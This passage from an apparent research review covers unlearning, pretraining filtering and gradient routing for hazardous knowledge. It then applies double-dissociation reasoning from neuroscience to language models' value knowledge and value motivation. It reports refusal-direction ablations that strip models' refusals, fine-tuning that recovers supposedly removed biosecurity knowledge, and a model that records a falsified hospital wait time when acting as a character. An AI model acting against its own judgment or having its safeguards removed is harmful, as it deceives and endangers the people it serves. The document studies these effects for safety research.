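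O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered training data at a larger scale in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens, after removing roughly one document in 12 for containing terms related to hazardous biology. The filtered models substantially resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on related text (about 305 million tokens), whereas several hundred steps or fewer had undone earlier safeguards. On the full WMDP biosecurity test, always choosing the longest option scores 46%. To reduce lucky guesses, O'Brien and colleagues dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone.

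They also fine-tuned the models on unrelated Wikipedia text. The filtered models' biosecurity scores did not change, while the scores of a model treated with Circuit Breaking, which like RMU disrupts activations on hazardous text, quickly recovered. Experiments in which other unlearned models regained biosecurity knowledge after training on school mathematics did not include filtered models for comparison. The Wikipedia result supports the view that such recovery comes from knowledge still in the weights rather than from a general improvement at answering questions.

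A model that was never trained on a subject can still learn it later. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, trained models on protein sequences instead of text and left out those of viruses. Fine-tuning on the missing sequences restored almost all of the lost performance with a modest amount of training. That amount, as a share of pretraining, rose with model size, whereas Rathi and Radford had found that it fell. Filtered models can also use information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models did well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer.

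### Choosing where the knowledge goes

Deleting part of a trained model often fails to remove knowledge because some of it is stored elsewhere. Knowledge localisation deals with this in advance by training the model to store a subject in weights set aside for it. The approach comes from *Gradient Routing* (2024), which proposed letting different training data update different parts of a network.

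Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology. In each layer they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 feed-forward neurons. Articles labelled as biology could change only the reserved weights $\theta_{\text{forget}}$, because the gradient for all the others was set to zero:

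$$\nabla_\theta=\{\nabla_{\theta_{\text{forget}}},\,0\}$$

For a tenth of the other articles, the researchers switched off the reserved weights so that the model would learn to work without them. They trained the whole model normally on the remaining articles. After training, they set the reserved weights to zero.

They then measured how much fine-tuning on biology each model needed to match one trained on all of Wikipedia. In the last column, the strictly filtered model serves as the never-trained model.

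| Method | Steps | Biology tokens | Savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million | 86% |
| Filtering out biology | 325 | 85 million | 7% |
| Localisation, then deletion | 350 | 92 million | 0% |
| Filtering out biology and related subjects | 350 | 92 million | – |

The localised model was trained on every biology article, yet it needed as many fine-tuning steps to relearn biology as a model trained without any articles on biology, medicine, chemistry or the environment. General damage may account for part of this, since localisation slightly worsened the model's predictions on other subjects. To test this, Shilov and colleagues compared it with filtered models whose training they had stopped early, at the same level of general ability. Late in fine-tuning, the localised model resisted relearning no better than the one filtered for biology alone.

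Localisation also works well despite labelling mistakes. In a test with English and Spanish children's stories, Shilov and colleagues left 144 million Spanish tokens unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model performed only as well on Spanish as an ordinary model whose training data included 965,000 Spanish tokens, 0.7% as many. Once training on labelled text has adapted the reserved weights to Spanish, unlabelled Spanish text mostly changes those weights too. Leakage into the other weights was smaller in larger models, although the largest tested had only 64 million weights.

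Later work has extended the method. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) gives each of several subjects its own removable module. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) applies the method to tendencies learned during reinforcement learning, in models with up to eight billion weights.

Moving knowledge that a model already has is much harder. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) tries to shift hazardous knowledge from a pretrained model into removable parts. Routing new training keeps new knowledge out of the original weights but doesn't remove the knowledge already there. With routing alone, the rest of the model scored 68.4% on the target knowledge, and the full method lowered this only to 64.3%.

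### Slow relearning without removal

A model can also take longer to relearn a subject than a model never trained on it takes to learn it. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical documents out of the pretraining data, then used some of them for gradient ascent, taking one ascent step after every 50 ordinary training steps. At about a billion weights, a model trained with filtering alone needed 0.10 million tokens of medical papers to predict such papers as well as a model trained on unfiltered data. The model trained with both filtering and gradient ascent needed 2.09 million, about 20 times as many, which makes its savings roughly −19.

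The model can't know less than nothing about medicine, so more complete removal probably doesn't explain the whole difference. It may explain some of it, since document filtering lets some medical text through, but a model trained with token filtering needed only 2.2 times as many tokens as the document-filtered one. Most of the rest is probably due to gradient ascent changing the weights in a way that makes learning harder. That change could also keep a relearning test from detecting knowledge that survived.

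This kind of test also measures factual knowledge less well than one with separate questions for retraining and testing. 100,000 tokens is about the length of a short novel, far too little to teach a model medicine, so the filtered model must have caught up partly by learning the style and vocabulary of medical papers.

These reservations apply to a recent method that changes how unlearning updates the weights. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Unlearning*, keep the usual losses, such as NPO and RMU, but treat each layer's weights as a matrix instead of a list of separate numbers. They write the gradient $G$ as a combination of independent patterns, the columns of $U$ and $V$, with strengths given by $\Sigma$. The update then drops the strengths:

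$$G=U\Sigma V^\top,\qquad W\leftarrow W-\eta\,UV^\top$$

If two patterns have strengths of 10 and 0.1, plain gradient descent moves the weights 100 times as far along the first as along the second, while the spectral update moves them equally far along both. This could help for the same reason as minor-component unlearning, which avoids the directions that retraining restores fastest, but Choi and colleagues did not test that explanation.

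They had models unlearn 10% of TOFU and then retrained them on a tenth of the forgotten material. They measured recovery by how little of an answer a model needed to be given before it could reproduce the rest. With the spectral update, models recovered less under every loss tested, and the model unlearned with NPO stayed close to the never-trained model throughout relearning.

That result is better than most methods achieve, but it comes from one small retraining set and facts the model had learned in fine-tuning. On WMDP, which tests knowledge from pretraining, spectral NPO left Zephyr-7B with 40.9% accuracy on the biosecurity questions even before any relearning. This is well above chance, which means that much of the knowledge was still available.

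*Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) likewise emphasizes which weights an unlearning method changes rather than how far it moves them. It reports that changing weights important to the forget set but not to the retain set improves resistance to recovery.

### Whether dispositions can be removed this way

Filtering seems to work less well for dispositions than for facts. O'Brien and colleagues tested published models whose pretraining data had been filtered for toxic and other harmful text, and found that they did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered models. The researchers suggest that a fact is precise and comes from a small number of documents, while a model needs no precise knowledge to be toxic or to go along with a harmful request. If a model that was never trained on such a tendency can pick it up from a few examples, a relearning test can reveal little about whether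 an unlearned model kept it.

A different problem with distillation is that a student model can acquire a disposition from outputs that seem unrelated to it. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues instructed a teacher model to love a particular animal and had it continue sequences of numbers. They fine-tuned a student on the numbers alone, and the student began to name that animal as its favourite. They called this subliminal learning and found that it depended on the teacher and student starting from the same model.

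A short calculation shows why the starting point matters. Suppose both models begin with the same weights and the teacher's then change by a small amount $\Delta$. Its outputs on any text change by about $J\Delta$, where $J$ records how strongly each output responds to each weight. If the student takes one small step towards those outputs, its weights change by $\eta J^\top J\Delta$, and the overlap between the two changes is

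$$\Delta^\top\big(\eta J^\top J\Delta\big)=\eta\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2\ge 0$$

The student therefore never moves against the teacher's change, whatever the text is about. If the two models start from different weights, $J$ differs between them and this is no longer guaranteed.

The effect is fragile in practice. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that it depended on the size of the adapter used for fine-tuning and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the prompt. One student model mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when the prompt began with the same standard instruction as in training, but in only 12.9% without that instruction, compared with 8.9% for the original model.

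A student with random weights should therefore be fairly safe from this kind of transfer. It is less clear whether UNDO is safe, because its student keeps a scaled-down copy of the teacher's weights, at three quarters of their original size in the WMDP experiment. Lee and colleagues tested UNDO on languages, arithmetic and hazardous knowledge, but not on a suppressed disposition.

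## What a double dissociation shows when the damage is reversible

Two abilities form a double dissociation if one kind of damage impairs the first and spares the second, while another kind does the reverse. Neuropsychologists have long treated this pattern as evidence that the two abilities have separate mechanisms. Most of their patients had permanently lost brain tissue. Unlearning and ablation often leave a language model's knowledge in its weights, so it is unclear how far the same inference applies to language models.

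### From brain injuries to mechanisms

Hans-Lukas Teuber introduced the term "double dissociation" in 1955. Damage to the temporal lobes, at the sides of the brain, impairs the ability to tell things apart by sight but not by touch. Davies (2010) explains in *Double Dissociation* that this might only mean that both abilities depend on the temporal lobes and that the visual one is more easily damaged. Damage elsewhere that impaired touch but spared sight would count against that explanation.

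The best-known early case concerns memory. After surgeons removed parts of both temporal lobes, a patient known as HM could still repeat six digits but could not commit new events to long-term memory. According to the leading theory of the 1960s, information reached long-term memory through short-term memory, so HM seemed to have lost only the later stage. The theory also implied that nobody could have the opposite problem. But another patient, KF, could recall only the first of two digits after a head injury, and still learned new material normally. When Elizabeth Warrington first described KF to Tim Shallice, he told her this was theoretically impossible. The case persuaded many psychologists that information can also reach long-term memory by a second route.

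The inference has four premises:

1. One intervention impairs A and spares B.
2. Another intervention impairs B and spares A.
3. When an ability is impaired, its mechanism is out of action.
4. A spared ability does not depend on anything that is out of action.

The conclusion is that A and B have separable mechanisms. To see how much this amounts to, let $M_A$ and $M_B$ be the sets of components on which A and B depend, and $D_1$ and $D_2$ the components that the two interventions put out of action. The premises give

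$$D_1\cap M_A\neq\varnothing,\quad D_1\cap M_B=\varnothing,\quad D_2\cap M_B\neq\varnothing,\quad D_2\cap M_A=\varnothing$$

so each ability needs at least one component that the other does not. HM alone establishes only half of this, because everything that short-term memory needs could still be part of what long-term memory needs. KF rules that out.

Two abilities that each depend on 1,000 components could share 999 of them and still dissociate completely. *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?* (Chater, 2003) gives the example of one person who is allergic to prawns but not peanuts, and another who is allergic to peanuts but not prawns. These two cases don't show that people digest the two foods with separate systems.

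Chater also gives a reason to doubt the fourth premise. People normally use their legs and right hand both to write on a blackboard and to pick fruit. Someone with an injured right hand can't write but can pick fruit with the left, and someone with injured legs can write from a chair but can't pick fruit. In each case, the task they can still do normally depends on the injured part, and they can do it only because there is another way. Self-repair creates the same problem in language models.

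Two patients can also appear to form a double dissociation when they have different amounts of damage to a single system that both tasks use. Suppose performance on one task stays high under mild damage and then drops sharply, while performance on another declines steadily. A mildly injured patient might score 95% on the first task and 70% on the second, and a severely injured patient 10% and 30%. Each patient does better on a different task, but the mildly injured patient outscores the other on both. Shallice therefore recommended also comparing the patients with each other on each task. If each outperforms the other on one task, different amounts of damage to one shared system can't explain the pattern.

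### Double dissociations in a single network

Even a pattern that passes this test may not come from separate systems. Patient CAV read 55% of abstract words but 36% of concrete ones, while patient PW read 67% of concrete words but 13% of abstract ones. Plaut (1995), in *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, examined a similar double dissociation in an artificial neural network with no separate components for the two kinds of words.

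The network learned to map the spellings of 40 words to their meanings, and the meanings to pronunciations. It represented each meaning as a set of features, with more features for concrete words than for abstract ones. One group of connections led from the letters towards the meaning, and a second group formed a loop that turned a rough meaning into an exact one. The loop contributed more to concrete words because they had more features. Cutting connections in the first group mainly impaired abstract words, and cutting connections in the loop mainly impaired concrete words, although both groups helped with both kinds.

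Bullinaria (2005), in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, accepts the result but thinks the disagreement is mostly about the word "module". The two groups of connections do different jobs, and the double dissociation correctly shows this. It would mislead only someone who concluded that one group handled abstract words and the other concrete words.

Bullinaria and Chater found in 1995 that double dissociations could appear in small networks that spread all their processing over all their units, but only because a single unit was sometimes important enough to act as a module by itself. In larger networks the double dissociations disappeared, leaving a one-way effect in which items that followed a general rule survived more damage than exceptions did. Avoiding the small-network artefact took tens or even hundreds of times as many units as the task needed.

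This result favours the traditional inference, since brains and language models are both large. But Bullinaria later found an exception in a network with 100 hidden units. He made the irregular items about 30 times as frequent in training as the regular ones, so that frequency protected the irregular items and regularity protected the rest. By choosing the kind and amount of damage carefully, he could produce a double dissociation that passed Shallice's test. Real vocabularies have a similar balance, because irregular words tend to survive in a language only if people use them often.

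One of the two impairments can arise without damage to the mechanism. In *Double dissociations never license simple inferences about underlying brain organization*, McClelland and Lupyan trained a single network to form the past tense of English verbs. When they removed 80% of its connections before training, it learned to get 75% of regular verbs right but only 22% of irregular ones. When they left the network whole but often hid the regular ending in its training examples, it got 38% of regular verbs and 97% of irregular ones right.

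Chance can also produce the pattern if researchers look at enough cases. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* (Juola and Plunkett, 2000) argues that the apparent double dissociations in its single-mechanism network were just the two tails of a bell curve. In *Double dissociations emerge in a “flat” attractor network*, Malharin and Magnuson (2023) trained ten simple networks to link the sounds of 80 words to their meanings, then cut connections at random. Damage to the same pathway impaired mainly concrete words in some copies and mainly abstract words in others. Someone who saw only one copy of each kind would have a convincing double dissociation. The same could happen to a researcher who tries hundreds of ablations on a language model and reports the two most selective.

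Davies grants that a double dissociation does not logically imply separate modules. One patient might see well at 9 degrees from the centre of gaze but not at 15, and another the reverse, although vision has no separate system for each angle. But no scientific theory follows logically from its evidence. Davies defends the argument as an inference to the best explanation, which only has to shift the balance between competing theories. KF's case favoured a theory with two routes into long-term memory over a theory with one, which could not explain it.

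This defence seems right, but it makes the argument's strength depend on the rival explanations in each case. The network examples mostly challenge the fourth premise, or an overly strong reading of the conclusion. When the damage is reversible, the mechanism may be intact and only access to it blocked. This is another rival explanation, and it concerns the third premise.

### Lost or inaccessible knowledge

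Neuropsychologists have faced this problem with patients who no longer seem to know what common words mean. In 1979 Warrington and Shallice distinguished patients who had lost the stored knowledge from patients who still had it but could not reliably retrieve it. They proposed that a patient who has lost some of the knowledge should fail on the same words in every session, and that cues should not help. A patient with an access problem should fail on different words each time and do better with a cue, such as a related word.

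Consistency is easy to measure by testing the same words twice. Suppose a patient can explain 50 of 100 words on Monday and 50 on Friday. If the knowledge of the other 50 is gone, the patient should explain the same 50 both times. If access fails at random, with a 50% chance for each word on each day, the patient should explain only about 25 of the words both times.

Critics replied that no such criterion is neutral between theories of how people store knowledge. Damage might weaken the stored knowledge of every word, so that each has a 50% chance of being strong enough to use on a given day. The patient would again get about 25 words right both times, even though the fault was in storage. Conversely, a permanent block on access to particular words would produce the same failures in every session. A cue might also help a patient use weakened knowledge by adding to what is left of it. The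 critics thought the distinction could be useful but found the evidence from patients far from compelling.

Consistency is even less informative about language models, because a model that always gives its most probable answer will fail on the same questions every time, whether the facts are gone or only blocked. Cues are more informative. Llama, for example, could still describe Harry Potter when cued in Russian, after it had apparently lost the ability to do so in English. As with relearning, though, a failure to respond to a cue does not show that the fact is gone.

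In animals, researchers can bypass cues and stimulate the cells involved in a memory. *United states of amnesia* (Ortega-de San Luis and Ryan, 2018) reviews an experiment on mice altered so that brain cells active during learning became sensitive to light. The mice received electric shocks in a particular box. Some then received a drug that blocks protein production, which usually prevents a lasting memory from forming. The next day they froze much less in that box than untreated mice, so by the ordinary test they had forgotten.

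A day later, in a different box, the experimenters shone light on the cells that had been active during the shocks, and the drugged mice froze as much as the untreated ones. When the drugged mice returned to the original box the next day, they still showed amnesia, so the light had given them temporary access to the memory without restoring normal recall.

Two controls make it unlikely that the light created the fear. Mice did not freeze when the light activated cells that had been made light-sensitive in a box without shocks. Mice also did not freeze if the experimenters had disrupted their learning by interfering with a connected brain region during the shocks. This second group resembles a never-trained model, because stimulation could not bring back a memory the animals had never stored.

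The drugged mice lacked the strengthened synapses that usually accompany a lasting memory, but the pattern of connections among the cells had survived. In *Where is the engram*, Ryan suggests that changes in synaptic strength make memories more or less accessible without destroying them. Later studies found similar results in mice bred to develop features of early Alzheimer's disease, and in ordinary forgetting. *Immune activation state modulates infant engram expression across development* reports that stimulation restored a fear that adult mice had learned at 17 days old and then lost.

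Freezing is a crude measure, and the memory might have lost detail that these tests could not detect. But the experiments show that an animal can fail every natural test of a memory while most of what produces the behaviour is still there. If one drug made a mouse fail a test of fear memory and another made it fail a test of memory for where food was, both memories could still be intact despite the double dissociation.

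### Switching brain regions off on purpose

Neuroscientists temporarily inactivate brain regions and regard the results as evidence about separate functions. The argument still works when the damage is reversible because it only requires a mechanism to be inactive during the test. If an animal still does B while a region's cells are silent, then B does not need those cells at that moment, whatever happens when they become active again.

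Reversible damage has some advantages over permanent damage. Bell and Bultitude (2018), in *Methods matter*, point out that researchers usually test patients days, weeks or years after an injury, when the brain may have reorganised itself. A drug that silences a small region takes full effect in 10 to 20 minutes and wears off within hours, which leaves little time for reorganisation. Researchers can also compare the same animal before and after the region is silenced.

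Temporary inactivation can show how control of a skill moves between brain regions over time. *Selective consolidation of learning and memory via recall-gated plasticity* cites a study of songbirds in which a region called LMAN at first drives a learned change to the song. The experimenters silenced LMAN briefly at different stages to measure how much of the change another pathway had come to control. They could not have followed this shift in a single bird with permanent lesions, because a region can be destroyed only once.

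The same reasoning applies to ablation while a model runs. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) studied recurrent networks, which process their inputs step by step, trained on 11 simple tasks. In one type of network, they found no two sets of neurons that supported separate tasks, and their index of double dissociation was zero. When they looked for directions in the activations instead, the index rose to 0.47. Setting the directions for one task to zero at every step impaired that task much more than the other, and vice versa.

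This reversible damage is good evidence that the network's activity for the two tasks was separable, but not that separate weights produced it. Saha and colleagues also separated grammar from meaning in language models, but they tested which sentences each set of directions grouped together rather than what the model could no longer do.

Even so, an ability that is lost when a region is silenced may not depend on what that region stores or computes. Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015), in *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, tested this with skills that animals were known to keep after permanent lesions. They trained rats to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart, and then injected a tiny amount of a silencing drug into the motor cortex. The rats became much worse at the task. They later destroyed the motor cortex in one of these rats, and ten days later that rat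 performed as well as before.

Practice can't explain the recovery, because the rat had not done the task in the meantime. It also returned to its own peculiar way of moving its paw. The instructions for the movement must have been outside the motor cortex, yet silencing that area had made the rat unable to use them.

Otchy and colleagues traced the cause in zebra finches. A region called Nif sends signals to another, HVC, which controls the timing of the song. When the researchers silenced Nif with a drug, the birds' songs resembled the babbling of young birds. Injecting the drug slightly above Nif, closer to HVC, had no effect, which rules out leakage into HVC as the explanation. But birds with Nif destroyed on both sides sang almost normally when they resumed singing two days later.

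Recordings from HVC during and after damage to Nif on one side explained the difference. Activity in HVC dropped at once, and the first songs, about an hour later, were partly degraded. By the second day the song was normal again and the activity pattern in HVC had largely returned, with much of that recovery happening overnight. The more of Nif the researchers had destroyed, the greater the initial disruption in HVC. In their computer model, HVC recovered because its cells became easier to excite, which made up for the missing input.

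Otchy and colleagues call a region permissive if an ability temporarily needs its activity but none of its information, and instructive if it supplies information or computation that the ability can't get elsewhere. We can't tell which kind a region is from a temporary inactivation that impairs singing and spares something else. The third premise was true in a sense, since a mechanism for the song was out of action. But that mechanism was HVC, and someone who knew only that the drug had gone into Nif would have thought it was Nif.

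Studies of eye movements have produced a similar conflict. Monkeys can still move their eyes after permanent damage to either of two brain regions, but not after damage to both, which suggests two independent pathways. Yet when researchers temporarily silenced one region and electrically stimulated the other, the eyes did not move about half the time. Bell and Bultitude favour the interpretation that the surviving pathway takes over only after a delay. In that case, the temporary damage gave the better picture of the normal brain, because the permanent damage hid the stimulated region's dependence on the silenced one.

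Permanent lesions can also mislead researchers about what they have disabled. Monkeys whose orbitofrontal cortex, a region above the eyes, had been removed by suction had trouble learning that a reward had moved from one object to another. When researchers killed the region's cells with a toxin that spared the nerve fibres passing through, the monkeys had no such trouble. A small cut aimed at those fibres caused the same problem as removing the region. The ability had depended on a connection between other regions. Similarly, a language model's answer can depend on a component that only carries it from one part of the model to another.

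Timing also makes comparison harder. Torok, Luebbert and colleagues (2023), in *Recovery of a learned behavior despite partial restoration of neuronal dynamics*, permanently silenced some of the inhibitory cells in a circuit that finches need for singing. The song was badly disrupted for about two months and then returned to its original form, although the cells stayed silent. The cells would therefore have seemed necessary if the birds had been tested in the first month, but not in the fourth. The birds also had time to practice during those two months, so their recovery is weaker evidence than the rats' of what survived the damage.

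### One store with two switches

Suppose that a system stores a single number $s$ and uses it for two abilities:

$$A=g_A\,s,\qquad B=g_B\,s$$

Each $g$ is a switch that can be 1 (on) or 0 (off). If $s$ is 5 and both switches are on, both outputs are 5. Turning off $g_A$ reduces A to zero and leaves B at 5, and turning off $g_B$ does the reverse. This is a perfect double dissociation. Turning a switch back on restores the lost ability at once, with no new information.

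A system with two stores, each containing a 5, would give the same results as the system with one store under every combination of switch settings. Destroying a store would distinguish them, because both abilities would fail in the one-store system and only one would fail in the two-store system. Changing what a store contains would also distinguish them. If someone taught the system through A that the number was now 7, and B began to produce 7 as well, the two abilities would share a store.

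Reversible damage is thus enough to support a claim about control. If two interventions repeatedly have opposite effects on A and B, with equal severity and without a general disruption that only looks selective, then A and B can be turned off separately in the system as tested. That may be enough for someone who only needs to block one ability temporarily.

A double dissociation shows that A and B have separate stores only if the researcher knows that the intervention reached the store and not just the route to it. When the intervention is a drug in a known brain region, recordings from connected regions can help determine this. *Spatiotemporal constraints on optogenetic inactivation in cortical circuits* reports that silencing one side of a motor area hardly affects the other side, while silencing the thalamus makes cortical activity collapse. With unlearning, researchers often do not know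 what the training changed, and the relearning tests suggest that it frequently changed only access.

Independence is a still stronger claim, because it says that one ability could exist without the other, or without what the other depends on. The system with one store can show a double dissociation even though its abilities are completely dependent, because any version of it that has A must also have everything B needs, except possibly the switch.

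An ability can also depend on something only during learning. The rats in Otchy and colleagues' experiment needed a motor cortex to learn the lever-pressing skill, but could perform it without one afterwards. Lesions in trained rats, whether permanent or temporary, could not have revealed this. Detecting this dependence requires intervening before learning begins, which for a language model means changing what it is trained on.

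## Value knowledge and value motivation

A language model can describe accurately what people value and still act against it, so it is tempting to conclude that a model could know human values without caring about them at all. Value knowledge is a model's ability to represent and state what people value or judge right. Value motivation is whatever in the model makes it act on those values, and it need not involve feelings. The argument that they are independent takes the form of a double dissociation:

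1. One intervention stops a model acting on human values, but the model still answers questions about them correctly.
2. Another intervention stops the model answering those questions correctly, but it still acts on the values.
3. Each intervention removes the ability that it impairs.
4. The ability that an intervention spares does not depend on anything the intervention removed.

If all four premises hold, a model could have value knowledge without value motivation, or the reverse. Most of the problems are with premise 3. If an intervention only suppresses value-driven behaviour, the model may still have the motivation. If it only suppresses what the model reports about values, the model's knowledge may still guide the behaviour that seems unaffected.

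Adding motivation to the example of one store with two switches shows how far this can go. Let $k$ be value knowledge, $m$ value motivation, and each $g$ a switch:

$$\text{report}=g_R\,k,\qquad \text{conduct}=g_C\,m\,k$$

Conduct depends on both $m$ and $k$ because a model that is motivated to avoid hurting people also has to know what hurts them. If everything starts at 1, turning off $g_C$ reduces conduct to 0 and leaves the report at 1. Setting $m$ to 0 does the same, so we can't tell from the scores whether the motivation is gone. Turning off $g_R$ instead reduces the report to 0 and leaves conduct at 1. Turning off $g_C$ and $g_R$ separately therefore produces a perfect double dissociation, even though conduct depends entirely on knowledge.

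Suppression weakens premise 2 more than premise 1. If a model stops acting on values but still describes them correctly, we have tested its knowledge directly, and the only doubt is whether some motivation remains. Even if some does, the experiment shows that knowledge is not enough to produce the conduct. If a model stops describing values but still acts on them, the knowledge may remain, and it would be the most likely cause of the good conduct. The experiment would then show only that a model can act on values without being able to talk about them. Similarly, most fluent English speakers can't state the rule for ordering adjectives, but they know it well enough to follow it.

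### Models that stop acting on values

Refusing harmful requests is the best-studied behaviour of this kind. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined a model's activations at two points in a prompt in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*. Activations at the last token of the user's request clustered by whether the request was harmful, even when the model went on to accept it. Activations at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after the markers that follow the request, clustered by whether the model refused.

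Zhao and colleagues tested whether the harmfulness and refusal signals do different things by asking models whether a harmless request could cause harm, with "Certainly" and "No" as the possible answers. Pushing the activations along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while pushing them along the refusal direction generally left it at "No". Fine-tuning that reversed a model's refusals also left its internal harmfulness signal largely unchanged, which is the pattern premise 1 describes.

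The two directions clearly have different effects, but the test with "Certainly" and "No" does not establish that the model's judgment of the request stayed the same, because "No" is also a natural way to refuse. In an online discussion of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, a reader asked what counted as a refusal in this test. Zhao and colleagues replied that it was the answer "No", and that the refusal direction mostly encodes a signal to output such words. The model may therefore have answered "No" because it was pushed along the refusal direction, regardless of how it judged the request.

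Another result suggests that the separation between recognising harm and refusing is only one-way. When Zhao and colleagues pushed activations along the harmfulness direction without asking about harm, the models refused harmless requests. Recognising harm therefore appears to lead to refusal, as one would expect if refusal depends on it.

*Knowing without Acting* (2026) reports a "causal double dissociation" between recognising harm and refusing. In its two results, changing a model's recognition of harm did not trigger refusal, and an ablation disabled refusal. A double dissociation would require a case where refusal survives the loss of recognition, and neither result shows one.

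How much ablating refusal harms moral judgment also depends on the model. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, compared several models, including OLMo-3-7B from the research institute Ai2 and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. An ablation that ended OLMo-3's refusals lowered its accuracy on moral judgments only from 0.75 to 0.73. In Llama-3.1, ablating refusal lowered this accuracy from 0.75 to 0.604, while random ablations of the same kind left it at about 0.747. OLMo-3 had refused only a quarter of the test requests before the ablation, so there was less refusal to remove.

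To find out what judgment and refusal were each based on, Reblitz-Richardson swapped moral information between the activations for matched requests, using more and more directions. In OLMo-3, swapping one direction produced 5% of the full effect on judgment, and swapping 16 produced 66%. The effect on refusal levelled off at about 24% of its full size, roughly what a single direction for harm could produce. The difference is suggestive but not statistically secure, because the experiment used only 42 pairs of requests. In Llama-3.1, refusal drew on moral information about as broadly as judgment did, which may be why ablating refusal in that model also impaired judgment.

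Refusal is only a small part of acting on values, and a model can learn it as a reaction to certain kinds of request. A broader test is whether a model does what it judges right when something else is at stake. *Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) tested this with 248 scenarios, written by Claude and GPT, in which breaking a moral norm brings some advantage. In one, Dana works at a hospital where the average emergency wait was 38 minutes, and a wait below 30 would earn a bonus that pays for three jobs, including Dana's. OLMo-3 consistently chose to record the true figure when asked what Dana should do, but it recorded 29 minutes in 20 of 32 runs when asked to act as Dana.

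In scenarios where the pressure had some effect, 19% of OLMo-3's actions were ones it had judged wrong, compared with 10% when the pressure was removed. Some of that 10% probably arises because the model reasoned before judging but not before acting. The difference is borderline by this measure but clearer in the probabilities the model assigned to each option.

This gap between judgment and action arose without anyone damaging the model, and it depends on training after pretraining. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct also acted against its own judgment, but Tulu 3, which Ai2 trained from the same pretrained Llama weights, showed no detectable gap. Models that start with the same knowledge can therefore come to differ in how far they act on it.

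The models with a gap may still have had the motivation. When OLMo-3 and Llama-3.1 reasoned about the stakes before acting, both moved back towards their own judgment, so something in them favoured the right action but did not determine their immediate choice. This may not have been concern for people. In a separate set of scenarios where following a written rule harmed someone who was absent, reasoning still moved OLMo-3 towards the rule.

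The sharpest contrast between knowing values and acting on them comes from *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026), which used an invented set of values. The researchers trained GLM-4.5-Air on documents about dispatchers who choose trading ships according to a charter. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 choices in which the charter and the pursuit of profit favoured the same ship. In new cases where the two conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When they replaced 164 of the examples with choices that put profit first, it followed the charter 13% of the time. Yet both versions knew the charter's clauses about equally well and claimed about equally often to prefer following rules to making a profit.

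The 164 examples were part of the same fine-tuning as the rest, so the second version may never have acquired the charter motivation. If so, it has the knowledge without the motivation, but not because the motivation was removed. However, the second version followed the charter much less as the charter's choice became more expensive, while price hardly affected the first. This would fit a model whose desire for profit outweighed its charter motivation, or one motivated only by price that became nearly indifferent when the prices were close. A recovery test could help decide between these explanations.

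### Models that stop reporting values

Premise 2 requires an intervention that takes away value knowledge and leaves value-driven behaviour intact. Researchers have made less progress here, partly because value knowledge is hard to take away selectively.

Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) found in *Value Entanglement* that many models mix up moral goodness with other kinds of goodness. They wrote 17 sentences about actions that ranged from very good to very bad, and made versions of each with more and more grammatical errors. The correlation between grammar and morality ratings was 0.05 for people and 0.46 for Qwen2.5-7B. On a grammar scale from −10 to 10, the model gave −3.77 to "I abandoned my children at a rest stop because they were being difficult", although the sentence is grammatical, and 9.29 to a sentence about paying for clean water projects. Moral content also influenced the model's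 estimates of what objects cost, but grammar and price had little influence on its moral ratings.

Cho and colleagues then tried to ablate the direction that separates good actions from bad ones. Subtracting it once, the usual method, gave no reliable effect, so they subtracted it twice:

$$h' = h - 2\langle h, v\rangle\, v$$

If $v$ points along the first coordinate, the doubled version changes an activation of (3, 4) to (−3, 4) rather than (0, 4), so it reverses the moral signal instead of deleting it. In the middle layers of Qwen2.5-7B, the doubled version lowered the correlation between the model's moral ratings and people's from 0.92 to 0.68.

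The model still knew a lot about morality. If its ratings had depended on that direction alone, reversing the direction should have reversed the ratings and made the correlation negative. It didn't, so much of the moral information must have reached the answer by another route. The doubled ablation also made the model's grammar ratings more accurate and raised the correlation between its price estimates and real prices from 0.20 to as much as 0.55. Interference from moral content can therefore be reduced, which is some evidence that the kinds of value are separable. Ordinary ablation failed, which is some evidence that moral knowledge doesn't lie along one removable direction. Cho and colleagues tested only ratings, so the experiment can't show whether a model with impaired moral knowledge still behaves well.

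In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) give another reason why selective removal is difficult. They looked for the attention heads that affect moral verdicts in 14 models, then tested whether those heads respond specifically to morality. The test used pairs of phrases that differ in a moral standard, such as comforting or mocking a crying child, and pairs that differ in prudence, manners, taste or the quality of evidence.

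The same attention heads handled both moral judgments and other judgments of conduct. Their share of the total effect was as large for the other judgments as for the moral ones, with a ratio of 1.00, plus or minus about 0.08. Removing the heads' output reduced a model's preference for the better option by a fifth to a quarter in both moral and non-moral cases. On moral scenarios from an existing benchmark, the reduction was 37 to 39%, compared with 1 to 3% after removing ten random heads.

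Ablating these heads would therefore impair a model's judgment of rudeness and recklessness as well as of wrongdoing. If the model then behaved worse, the cause could be a general loss of judgment, and if it still behaved well, the cause could be the remaining three quarters of the preference. Liga and colleagues found an effect more specific to morality. In eight models, they removed or exchanged the direction that carries information about which standard applies. In seven, this weakened moral verdicts by 2 to 11% and other verdicts by less or not at all. The effect is too small to count as removing value knowledge.

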